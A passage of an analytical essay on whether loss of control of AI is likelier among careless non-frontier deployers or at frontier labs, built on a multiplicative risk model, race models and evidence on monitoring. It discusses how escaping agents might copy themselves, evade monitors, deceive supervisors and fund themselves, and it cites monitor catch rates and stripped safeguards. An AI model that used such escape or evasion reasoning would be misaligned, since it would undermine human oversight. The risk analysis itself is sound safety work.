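# Loss of control outside the frontier labs: does weaker safety practice outweigh weaker capability?

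## Who deploys AI outside the frontier labs, and what losing control means

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. Discussion tends to focus on the frontier labs, the companies (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) that train the most capable models. Many others run AI too, including start-ups that build products on it and hobbyists who run downloaded models on their own computers. A thief who stole a lab's model could also run it.

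Those who deploy AI outside the frontier labs usually run weaker systems and supervise them less. Is loss of control more likely where capability is highest or where safety practice is worst? One view is that only the most capable systems could escape human control permanently, which makes carelessness elsewhere a smaller problem. The opposing view is that a somewhat weaker system that nobody is watching is more likely to escape than a more capable one under supervision.

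Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* leans towards the view that weaker capability matters more, arguing that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best downloadable ones, which gives the world time to prepare. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* leans towards weaker safety practice, arguing that people can easily strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, which would undermine most of the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

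### What counts as losing control

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, if an AI system ignores its owner but the company hosting it can switch it off, somebody still has control. Bengio and colleagues set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI by relying on it too much.

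Other definitions are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers cases where people can no longer reliably steer, change or turn off a model, whether or not the loss is hard to reverse. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, because it includes systems that behave contrary to their operator's instructions. Read literally, that includes any coding assistant that edits the wrong file.

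Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed these definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no consensus, and instead proposed a scale based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). At the low end, "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss is roughly the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national in scale. On this scale, the definition from Bengio and colleagues covers strict loss and the more expensive part of bounded loss.

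Almost everything that has gone wrong so far counts as deviation. In a control incident, an AI system acts against its operator's wishes in the real world, but people stop it or it stops by itself, and the damage is limited. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, similarly distinguishes single instances of unsanctioned behaviour from humans becoming unable to steer or shut down the system.

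The distinction matters because a group of deployers can produce many control incidents and still pose little risk of unrecoverable loss of control. A thousand deleted folders are good evidence that agents often go wrong and that people give them too much access, but poor evidence on whether any of those agents could have kept going once its owner wanted it stopped. A clean record is also limited evidence of safety, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, so a lab can miss a dangerous tendency until the model is in use.

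Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model for download increases that risk. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, also releases downloadable models. There are no cases of loss of control to compare, with either downloadable or closed models, and Bengio and colleagues still call the scenarios hypothesised. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that release makes no difference, and any comparison between groups of deployers has to be based on the ingredients of the risk.

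### The three conditions

Bengio and colleagues name three ingredients, all of which would have to be present.

The system needs enough *capability* to undermine human control. The relevant skills probably include planning and acting over long periods, deceiving people, disabling or evading monitoring, and copying itself to new machines. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no current system had this capability. They also reported that the length of task an AI system can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly.

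It also needs a harmful *propensity*, a tendency to use those skills in ways its operator does not want. A system might be able to switch off its monitoring but never do so. Training can produce harmful propensities unintentionally. Sometimes the training target is a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no more accurate. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have seen that fault without moving the coin, which is why the amount of testing a developer does matters so much.

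Finally, the *environment* must give the AI the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues break this down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach (the internet, cloud computers, other software), and what it has permission to do there. A model that can only answer customers' questions in a chat window has no way to rent a server, but the same model could rent one if it had the password to a company's cloud account. Stix and colleagues focus on this condition because little is yet known about the other two, while people can already restrict permissions. They recommend the old security rule of least privilege, which is to give the system only the access it needs for its task.

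Low capability and poor safety practice thus affect different conditions for losing control. A weak model may not meet the capability condition, however carelessly its owner runs it. Careless training and deployment make the propensity and environment conditions easier to meet, but they do not directly give a model skills it lacks. How far a deployer can shift each condition depends on what the deployer has.

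### Weights, fine-tuning, scaffolds and agents

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

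By itself, a language model only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, lets it act. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes many steps by itself toward a goal. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, describes the scaffold of an agent built on one of OpenAI's downloadable models. It includes everything except the weights: a fixed text that precedes every request and frames the task, code that detects the model's tool requests and passes them to the file system or a program runner, and code that extracts the final answer.

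Much of the practical supervision happens in the scaffold. If the model produces a command to delete a folder, the scaffold can run it, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves. Whoever wrote or configured the scaffold chose that response in advance. Scaffolds can also provide tools and memory that let a model finish tasks it could not finish alone, so whoever trained the model does not fully determine whether the capability condition is met.

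Companies release models at several levels of access, which Bengio and colleagues list from fully closed to fully open. For control, the important difference is between renting a model and downloading it. A customer who rents a model sends requests to the company's computers and receives only the output. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Websites can later remove the file, but people who already have it can keep running and sharing it.

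### Four kinds of deployer

A non-frontier deployer is anyone outside the frontier labs who runs, modifies or builds on a model. The label covers people in very different positions.

| Deployer | Typical model | Who shaped its behaviour | Outside oversight that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer who trains or fine-tunes | An adapted open-weight model | The original developer, then the small developer | None by default; a cloud host can shut down machines |
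| Hobbyist running an open-weight model | A small, compressed open-weight model | The original developer, unless someone has altered it | Little or none, especially on a home computer |
| Holder of stolen weights | A frontier model | The frontier lab, until the holder alters it | None from the lab |
| Renter with their own scaffold | A frontier model | The frontier lab | The provider can watch requests and cut off access |

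Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so small developers mostly adapt what others have released. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, reported growth to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, with users increasingly making their own versions. Alibaba told reporters in August 2026 that its Qwen family alone had more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Downloads overstate the number of deployers, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. Tse and colleagues point out two ways adapted models go wrong without bad intent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the original safety training, and a flaw in a popular base model passes into everything built on it and stays there unless each downstream developer installs a fix.

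Hobbyists are harder to count, but a joint scan by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys gives a partial view. Over 293 days, *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models locally, and had left it open to the internet. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so someone had changed that setting on each one. About 48% advertised the ability to call tools, so their models could in principle run code or operate other software. At least 201 used standard instructions that tell the model to drop its safety limits.

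The scan missed every properly configured machine, so it undercounts local AI and over-represents careless owners. It also included machines at large cloud companies, not all of which are hobby projects. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. A model that can call tools is not necessarily working as an unattended agent.

The scan also found that the most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, and that most were in a compressed format that fits on ordinary hardware. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights, and Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The usual estimates of how far open models trail the frontier compare the best open model with the best closed one, so the typical hobbyist's model is probably a good deal further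 behind than they suggest.

Holders of stolen weights, by contrast, would have a frontier model and no obligation to supervise it. Bengio and colleagues observe that thieves would also lack companies' reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, so there may not be anyone in this group yet.

People who rent a frontier model and run it in their own scaffold complicate the trade-off between capability and practice, because they give up little or no capability. A renter can give an agent every password in the company, turn off the approval prompts and leave it running overnight. The provider can still intervene, because the agent has to send a request to the provider's computers each time it needs the model. The provider can inspect that traffic, and closing the account cuts off the agent's access to the model.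 The agent also has no copy of the weights to take elsewhere.

That is a real advantage over open weights, where, as SentinelLABS notes, monitoring and cut-off largely do not exist, but it is easy to overrate. Tse and colleagues say providers have a narrow view of what customers actually do. The abuse teams SentinelLABS describes look for activity such as spam, phishing and network attacks, so they may mistake an agent wrecking its own operator's database for ordinary programming work. Closing the account also does not stop programs the agent has already started on other machines.

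### Accident, deliberate release and misuse

In an accident, the operator loses control of the system without meaning to. The cause may be misalignment, meaning that the system's propensities conflict with what people intended. It may also be what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, a fault with no misaligned goal behind it. They expect occasional malfunctions even if someone solves alignment.

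In a deliberate release, a person starts an agent with the aim that nobody, including that person, should control it. Bengio and colleagues mention malice and the belief that humans should have less control over AI as possible motives. They add that some people who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them on ethical grounds, and that nobody knows how common such people are or whether they could succeed. If nobody could recall a released agent, that would be loss of control even though the agent had done exactly what its operator asked. Because the person supplies the harmful propensity, good safety training helps only if it survives that person's attempts to remove it. Open or stolen weights suit such a person far better than a rented model, which the provider can cut off. The agent would still need to be capable enough to survive other people's efforts to stop it.

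Misuse means that someone keeps control of an AI system and uses it to do harm, such as breaking into computers. This is Tse and colleagues' main worry about open weights, but it is not loss of control, since the operator can still stop the system. Misuse can turn into accidental loss of control if a criminal's hacking agent spreads to targets its owner never chose and keeps going when the owner tries to halt it. A victim who saw only the incoming attack would often be unable to tell whether the operator was still in control. It may also be impossible to find the operator and ask. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network behind nearly a fifth of the machines it found.

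## A simple model of how capability and safety practice combine

Nobody loses control of an AI system unless capability, propensity and environment are all in place. That suggests multiplying them, because a group of deployers that is close to zero on one condition then has a low risk whatever the other two look like. A simple way to do this is to count the agents that go wrong in a year and follow them through two further stages:

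R = N × u × (1 − d) × k

N is the number of deployments in a group. u is the yearly chance that the agent in one deployment starts an unauthorised course of action, such as copying itself to a machine its owner never gave it. d is the chance that a person or an automatic check stops it in time, so 1 − d is the chance that nothing does. k is the chance that an unstopped run becomes unrecoverable. R is the expected number of unrecoverable losses from the group each year. When R is small, it is nearly equal to the yearly probability of at least one such loss.

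Safety practice acts mainly on u and d. Training and testing lower u, while supervision, limits on access and incident response raise d. Capability acts mainly on k, which also depends on the defences the agent meets outside. But capability also lowers d, because a more capable agent is better at getting past its supervisors.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show how the factors trade off against each other and are not estimates of anything.

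| | Frontier labs | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments (N) | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Chance of an unauthorised course per year (u) | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Chance that nothing stops it in time (1 − d) | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Unstopped runs per year | 0.5 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Everyone else produces 3,000 times as many unstopped runs as the frontier labs, so the two groups pose the same risk if each of the outsiders' unstopped runs is 3,000 times less likely to become unrecoverable. At this break-even ratio, if one in 1,000 unstopped frontier runs became unrecoverable, one in three million of the outsiders' would, and each group's risk would be 0.0005 a year.

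The number of deployments contributes more to the 3,000 (a factor of 100) than carelessness does (a factor of 30, from 3 × 10). If every outsider adopted the labs' practice, outsiders would still produce 100 times as many unstopped runs as the labs. Whether poor practice makes up for weaker capability therefore depends on whether we compare single deployments or whole groups. A single careless deployment is worse than a lab's unless its weaker model cuts k by more than a factor of 30. The first loss of control is more likely to come from the outsiders as a group unless their weaker models cut k by more than a factor of 3,000.

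The count of deployments is also the least certain number in the table. If the labs ran 100,000 agents internally, the factor of 100 would disappear and the break-even ratio would fall to 30. Many outside deployments are chat programs with no tools, whose u is close to zero.

### How fast the odds fall with capability

Now suppose that k falls tenfold for every four months of capability lag. Getting from 1 down to 1/3,000 takes about three and a half tenfold steps, so the outsiders would need to trail by about 14 months to break even. If k instead falls tenfold for every single month of lag, 3.5 months is enough. (In general, the break-even lag is the number of months per tenfold fall, multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the break-even ratio.)

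Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in N moves the break-even lag by only one step, which is four months on the gentle curve and one month on the steep curve. The steepness of the curve matters far more. Astral Codex Ten gives the best closed models a six-month lead. With that lag and the same carelessness in both cases, the gentle curve cuts k about 32-fold, and the outsiders still carry about 95 times the labs' risk. The steep curve cuts k a millionfold, and the labs carry more than 300 times the outsiders' risk. The labs' risk becomes the larger one when k falls tenfold in less than about 1.7 months, but nobody has measured the real slope.

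One argument for a steep curve is that a lasting escape probably takes a series of successes: getting money or stolen access, renting a machine, copying the weights, restarting after a shutdown, and staying hidden. If an escape takes ten steps, an agent that manages each step 90% of the time completes the series about 35% of the time, while an agent that manages each step 50% of the time completes it about 0.1% of the time. A 1.8-fold difference in the success rate per step therefore becomes about a 350-fold difference in k over ten steps, and more than a 3,000-fold difference over 14.

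Retries undo much of this. If both agents get three attempts at every step, their success rates over ten steps become about 99% and 26%, less than a fourfold difference. Whether an agent gets a second attempt depends largely on whether anyone noticed the first one fail. So poor supervision probably raises k as well as lowering d, and it helps weak agents most.

### A sharp threshold

In the extreme case, k might be zero below some threshold of capability and substantial above it. The break-even ratio is then irrelevant for any group below the threshold, because multiplying a k of zero by 3,000 still gives zero. However carefully they work, the frontier labs carry all the risk from when they cross the threshold until others do. After that, the outsiders' numbers and carelessness count in full. The February 2026 judgement by Bengio and colleagues in effect put both groups below the threshold.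 If that is right, a frontier lab will be the first to cross it.

A single threshold for the whole world is too simple, though, because an agent too weak to survive on a bank's network might last for months on neglected home computers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which every actor has its own threshold. Carlsmith compares an actor's safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, with its capability frontier, the level it has developed or deployed. In this model, deployment is safe if and only if the safety range exceeds the capability frontier.

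Subtracting safety practice from capability gives different results from the multiplicative model. A hobbyist with little skill and a weak model may pose no risk, in which case a hundred thousand such hobbyists pose none either. A lab with excellent safety practice is still unsafe if its models are too capable for that practice. The most dangerous deployer is the one whose capability most exceeds its safety practice, and it may be neither the most capable nor the most careless.

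### Faults that come together

The formula multiplies averages, which is valid only if the factors vary independently, and they may well not. If a capable model deliberately deceives its supervisors, they are more likely to miss an unauthorised run, and that run is also more likely to end badly. Suppose one in 100 of a lab's unauthorised runs involves such deception, with an 80% chance of going unstopped and then 100 times the usual chance of becoming unrecoverable. The overall share of runs that go unstopped, 1 − d, can still be only 5%, but the lab's true risk is about eight times what the averages imply. A lab that tested its monitoring on ordinary mistakes would not detect this extra risk.

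Deployments can also share a fault, such as one inherited from a popular base model. Suppose the outsiders' 3% is the chance each year that all 100,000 agents go wrong together, rather than 3,000 going wrong separately over the year. The average is still 1,500 unstopped runs a year, but 97 years in 100 would have none and the other three would have 50,000 each.

If each run independently had a 1 in 15,000 chance of becoming unrecoverable, this bunching would *lower* the yearly chance of at least one loss from about 10% to about 3%, because the losses would be concentrated in fewer years. But k is unlikely to stay constant, because fifty thousand simultaneous runs would strain the people who respond to them, and the agents might help one another. The frontier labs have a smaller version of this problem, since all their deployments may run on a few models behind a few monitoring systems, and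 one blind spot could cover hundreds of agents.

### Adding time

An unrecoverable loss can happen only once, so it matters who is exposed first. A useful measure here is the hazard, the chance per month that the loss happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which comes to a probability of about 11% over a year.

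Suppose the labs reach one dangerous level of capability six months before everyone else. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that the hazard of loss of control at this level is 0.5% a month from the labs' systems and 1% a month from everyone else's. During the first six months, only the labs' systems pose this risk, and the chance of loss of control is about 3%. Once the others catch up, they account for two thirds of the continuing risk. A year after the labs first reached this level, the two groups have accumulated equal hazards, and from then on the others' total is larger.

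The 1% is a favorable assumption for the outsiders. If they had caught up completely and nothing else had changed, their hazard would be 3,000 times the labs', not twice. For it to be only twice, the world would have to use those six months to cut an escaped agent's chances about 1,500-fold. If the invented ratio is anywhere near right, the argument that a lag makes open models tolerable depends on "time to prepare" producing a reduction of roughly that size.

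The frontier labs also keep advancing, so by the time other developers reach a given level of capability, the labs are at a new one, with dangers nobody has met before. Other developers eventually account for most of the risk if one level holds most of the danger, but the labs continue to account for most of it if each new level is much more dangerous than the last.

### Weakest links and best shots

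Well before the question came up for AI, economists studied how separate efforts combine into a shared result in their work on public goods, which benefit everyone whoever pays for them. The result can depend on the total effort, the weakest link or the best shot. A flood wall follows the weakest-link rule because it is only as good as its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, one success is enough for everybody. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how people behave under all three rules. The experiments strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, is least common under the weakest-link rule, where nobody else can make up for a shortfall, and most common under the best-shot rule.

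R = N × u × (1 − d) × k is a total-effort model, since every deployment adds to the risk. In a weakest-link model, the worst deployer alone would determine the risk, regardless of how many others there were. For that to hold, the worst deployer's agents must have a real chance of succeeding. A hobbyist with an eight-billion-parameter model adds no risk if k is zero for that model, whereas one careless holder of a frontier model might account for all of it. The weakest-link model therefore fits a thief with stolen weights better than it fits the large population of hobbyists.

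Safety research looks more like a best shot. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied a related scheme by the economist Scott Barrett. It put the technical problems of safe AI under "single best effort", alongside asteroid defence, and a country's temptation to keep the benefits of superintelligent AI for itself under "mutual restraint", alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts was considering a world in which governments lead AI development, and it put nothing in the weakest-link column, where Barrett lists eradicating diseases and securing nuclear materials.

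It is hard to keep that column empty once anyone can download a capable model. If one lab discovers and publishes a reliable way to keep agents under control, everyone could benefit, but each deployer still has to use it. The experimental result is only slightly reassuring here, because people in a weakest-link experiment know that their own contribution could decide the outcome, whereas someone who leaves an agent running overnight on a home computer has little reason to think theirs could.

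### When the leader cuts corners

So far this section has assumed that the labs' safety practice is good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can erode it. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

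A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards the others, which determines how much it minds losing to them. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Let Δ be the lead, e the enmity between the teams, and s the leader's safety, which is also the chance that its AI works. To overtake, the second team has to drop its safety below the leader's by more than Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e), where 1 − e is the value it places on a rival's success. It is willing to lose as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, because any more would tempt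 the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In this model all the danger comes from the most capable team, because it always wins and the losers' safety choices have no consequences. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability, up to the maximum, so weaker teams skimp more. Adding teams can reduce the danger in this version, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

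Much of this follows from the assumption that only the first AI matters and nobody who comes second can cause a disaster. That amounts to setting k at zero for everyone except the winner, which is the point at issue. The effect of a small lead still applies, however. In the public-information version, halving the lead halves the leader's safety. A short capability lag would then raise the risk in two ways, by giving outsiders more capable agents and by pushing the labs to take less care.

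Gan's paper on racing labs reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A catastrophe at one lab ruins them all, so each lab weighs only its own share of the damage its speed might do, but keeps the full reward for getting ahead. In the paper's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research.

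Gan also derives a result that favours openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's frontier, so the labs would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read them too. The result also covers only labs that share one frontier, not careless deployers behind it. It therefore gives a reason why open publication might make the labs safer, but doesn't address the risk from outsiders.

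### Faults that reproduce

The formula leaves out the possibility that one year's failures make the next year's more likely. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of AI governability that centres on this possibility. In the model, some of the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI is cooperative and helps people oversee and correct the systems that follow. The rest is uncooperative and tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee.

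Uncooperative labour grows in two ways. Cooperative AI and human developers produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and uncooperative labour produces more of itself. Against this, people and cooperative AI build up monitoring and fixes, while uncooperative AI works on evading them. Leaving out some detail, the uncooperative part of new production is

(1 − share of misbehaviour already fixed) × (leakage + self-reproduction)

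Leakage corresponds to u, and the first bracket corresponds to 1 − d. The new element is self-reproduction, which feeds the output back in as an input.

For its central case, EleutherAI starts with 5% of AI labour being uncooperative. It takes an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5%, from tests and monitoring at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and assumes developers' checks cover half of what goes on. It puts leakage at about 6% and assumes uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour. From the misbehaviour scores in five of Anthropic's model reports, it estimates that a known kind of misbehaviour halves about every four months.

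With those figures, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats, somewhat arbitrarily, as the start of high risk. If fixes kept covering the same share of misbehaviour as today, about 28%, the uncooperative share would settle near 16%. The rest of the rise comes from evasion making the monitoring less effective. The share would stay under 10% with about three times as much monitoring, with a fix rate about six times higher, or with leakage at half the estimated rate. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures.

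The central figure depends heavily on EleutherAI's choice to count all of today's misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself. Hardly any of it does, but EleutherAI counts it this way because it expects more to do so in future. If only a tenth reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter illustrated version, names the point at which misbehaviour no longer needs human help as the most important thing to understand.

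There is no separate careless group in this model, only misbehaviour of the kind that frontier labs measure. So it cannot say whether outsiders add more risk than labs do. It does show that control could slip away inside well-run companies, without any escape from a neglected server. It also suggests how outsiders would have to matter. Changing the starting share makes no difference to where the model ends up, whereas a lasting change in leakage does. A single runaway agent from a careless start-up would therefore wash out, but a steady flow of contaminated training data or flawed base models into the labs' own development would not. (EleutherAI does not model sudden events, so a single catastrophic escape is outside its scope.)

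The worked example's assumption that frontier labs stop 95% of their unauthorised runs may be too high. In studies of monitors watching for agents with hidden side tasks, catch rates ranged from about 30% to about 90%, depending on what the monitor could see, and catching an agent doesn't always mean stopping it in time. If labs stopped only half their unauthorised runs, their advantage on 1 − d would disappear, the break-even ratio would drop from 3,000 to 300, and the break-even lag on the gentle curve would shrink from 14 months to 10. EleutherAI expects monitoring to be weakest when leading models do work they have only just become capable of, which is where frontier labs spend their time.

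### Could the risk peak just behind the frontier?

Good safety practice limits risk at the labs, and weak models limit it among hobbyists. A fast follower, meaning a deployer a few months behind the frontier with none of the labs' safety practices, might have neither protection. Whether risk peaks there depends on whether practice or k falls faster with distance from the frontier.

The table applies the same invented figures to a single deployment. The careful frontier lab scores 1, and every developer behind it is assumed to be 30 times as careless.

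| Deployer | Risk if k falls tenfold per 4 months | Risk if k falls tenfold per month |
|---|---|---|
| Careful frontier lab | 1 | 1 |
| Careless, 1 month behind | 17 | 3 |
| Careless, 3 months behind | 5 | 0.03 |
| Careless, 6 months behind | 0.95 | 0.00003 |
| Careless, 12 months behind | 0.03 | practically zero |

On both curves, the most dangerous deployment is by a careless follower close behind the lab. The danger zone extends almost six months behind the frontier on the gentle curve and about six weeks on the steep one. However, the table assumes that safety practice collapses as soon as a deployer falls behind the frontier. If practice instead got worse gradually over a year or more, risk on the steep curve would not peak behind the frontier. The number of deployers also matters, and presumably far fewer are one month behind than twelve.

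Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a leader and a follower. The follower starts six months behind, gets most of its early progress from the spread of the leader's work, and builds safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Each side's hazard of a catastrophic failure or loss of control rises with the capability of its models and the speed of its progress, and falls as its safety knowledge grows.

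When both sides race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, of which 67 points come from the leader and 13 from the follower. When the leader holds capability research to 5% of its computing power and raises safety research to 25%, the total falls to 41%, with 11 points from the leader and 31 from the follower (figures are rounded). If the leader cuts capability research to 0.85% of its computing power, almost as low as it can go without being overtaken, the total rises to 67%, of which 64 points come from the follower.

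The risk levels mean little, since Gan built the model around an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader developing at full speed, and calls the calibration illustrative. The shift between the columns is more informative. The follower was just as careless in every run, but it came to dominate the risk because the leader became safer and the slower race gave the follower more months at dangerous levels of capability. So where the risk lies depends partly on what the labs do, and slowing the frontier would tend to move it towards whoever is next.

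Another assumption favours the leader's camp. In the main results, Gan assumes that the danger from the follower ends when the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader's AI can then protect everyone. If the follower instead keeps going until it finishes too, the full-speed race ends in catastrophe 99% of the time and the 5% slowdown 86% of the time. Better safety practice by the follower then makes a large difference. With a somewhat milder slowdown by the leader, the total risk of catastrophe would fall from 90% to 51% if the follower learned safety as fast as the leader.

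Theory gives followers a motive to be careless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a game between two firms in which risk grows as capability outruns a slowly rising safety threshold. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races only up to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. This is nearly the reverse of the public-information race in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, where the danger comes from the leader. The results differ partly because only the winner can cause a disaster in Armstrong's model. A leader that slows down in that model may also lose everything, whereas a leader in the 2026 game can pause and still be ahead afterwards.

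There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their chance of a setback if they won. Among the 338 participants, those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one.

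This is weak evidence that followers are careless. Neither preregistered hypothesis held up, and the researchers looked for an effect of race position only afterwards. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Winners also played unsafe more often than losers on average, which is unsurprising because unsafe play is faster. A person who is half a step behind in a laboratory game also has little in common with a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model and isn't racing anyone.

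Followers have one advantage, which is that by the time a model reaches them, its original developer and early users have had months to find its faults, and a fix may be available. For this reason, EleutherAI suggests that companies could deliberately use older, better-understood systems to do AI development. Followers benefit only if they install the fix and if the earlier users worked in a way that exposed the fault.

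People who rent a frontier model are the closest followers because they have no lag. If they ran 1,000 of the 100,000 outside deployments and were as careless as the rest, they would produce 15 unstopped runs a year, compared with the labs' 0.5, and weaker capability would not reduce that number. The provider's oversight is the only remaining safeguard. To bring the renters down to the labs' level, it would have to catch 29 of every 30 runaway agents that the renters had missed.

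## What a weaker model cannot do, and for how long

People who rent a frontier model have no capability lag, but everyone else outside the labs does. Weaker models lower k, the chance that an unstopped run becomes unrecoverable, only if staying out of control takes abilities they lack. Some of the relevant abilities give an agent a little benefit even at low skill, while others are worth almost nothing below a certain level.

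### Causing an incident is easier than surviving one

An agent needs very little ability to cause a control incident. With the right password, it can delete a folder by mistake with one command. More serious incidents can still end quickly. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents that AISI was testing in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

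Staying out of control after people notice is harder, and how much harder depends on who responds. If the owner just closes the laptop the agent is running on, the agent needs only one copy on another machine to survive. If the response is determined, hosting companies close accounts, security firms share ways of spotting the agent, and software makers fix the flaws it relies on. The agent then has to keep succeeding against people who adapt to it.

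The main evaluations do not test models against active defenders. The simulated networks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* have none, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Results from such tests are therefore better evidence of what weak models can't do than of what strong ones can. A model that fails unopposed would presumably also fail against defenders, but one that passes might soon be stopped by them.

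### Working for a long time without help

Evaluators often measure this ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which tests how well AI works independently. Mozilla's report gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic released in February 2026, and estimates that open-weight models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. At any one time, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones can, so if the best closed models have a 12-hour horizon, that of open-weight models would be about seven hours.

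A longer horizon always helps, so there is no obvious threshold, but modest differences in horizon compound as tasks get longer. Suppose that a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of work and that the agent never gets a second try. If an escape takes 40 hours of skilled work, the 12-hour model succeeds about 10% of the time and the seven-hour model about 2%. If it takes 160 hours, the chances are about one in 10,000 and one in 10 million.

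In the worked example, the outsiders' k had to be 3,000 times lower than the labs' for the two groups to pose equal risk. On these assumptions, a 4.4-month lag lowers k that much only if an escape takes about 190 hours of flawless work. Nobody knows how long an escape would actually take, and retries would again narrow the difference between strong and weak models.

### Money, computing power and copies

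Running a model costs money every hour, so an agent that funds itself will stop without anyone intervening if it earns less than it spends. If it earns somewhat more than it spends, it can eventually pay for a second copy.

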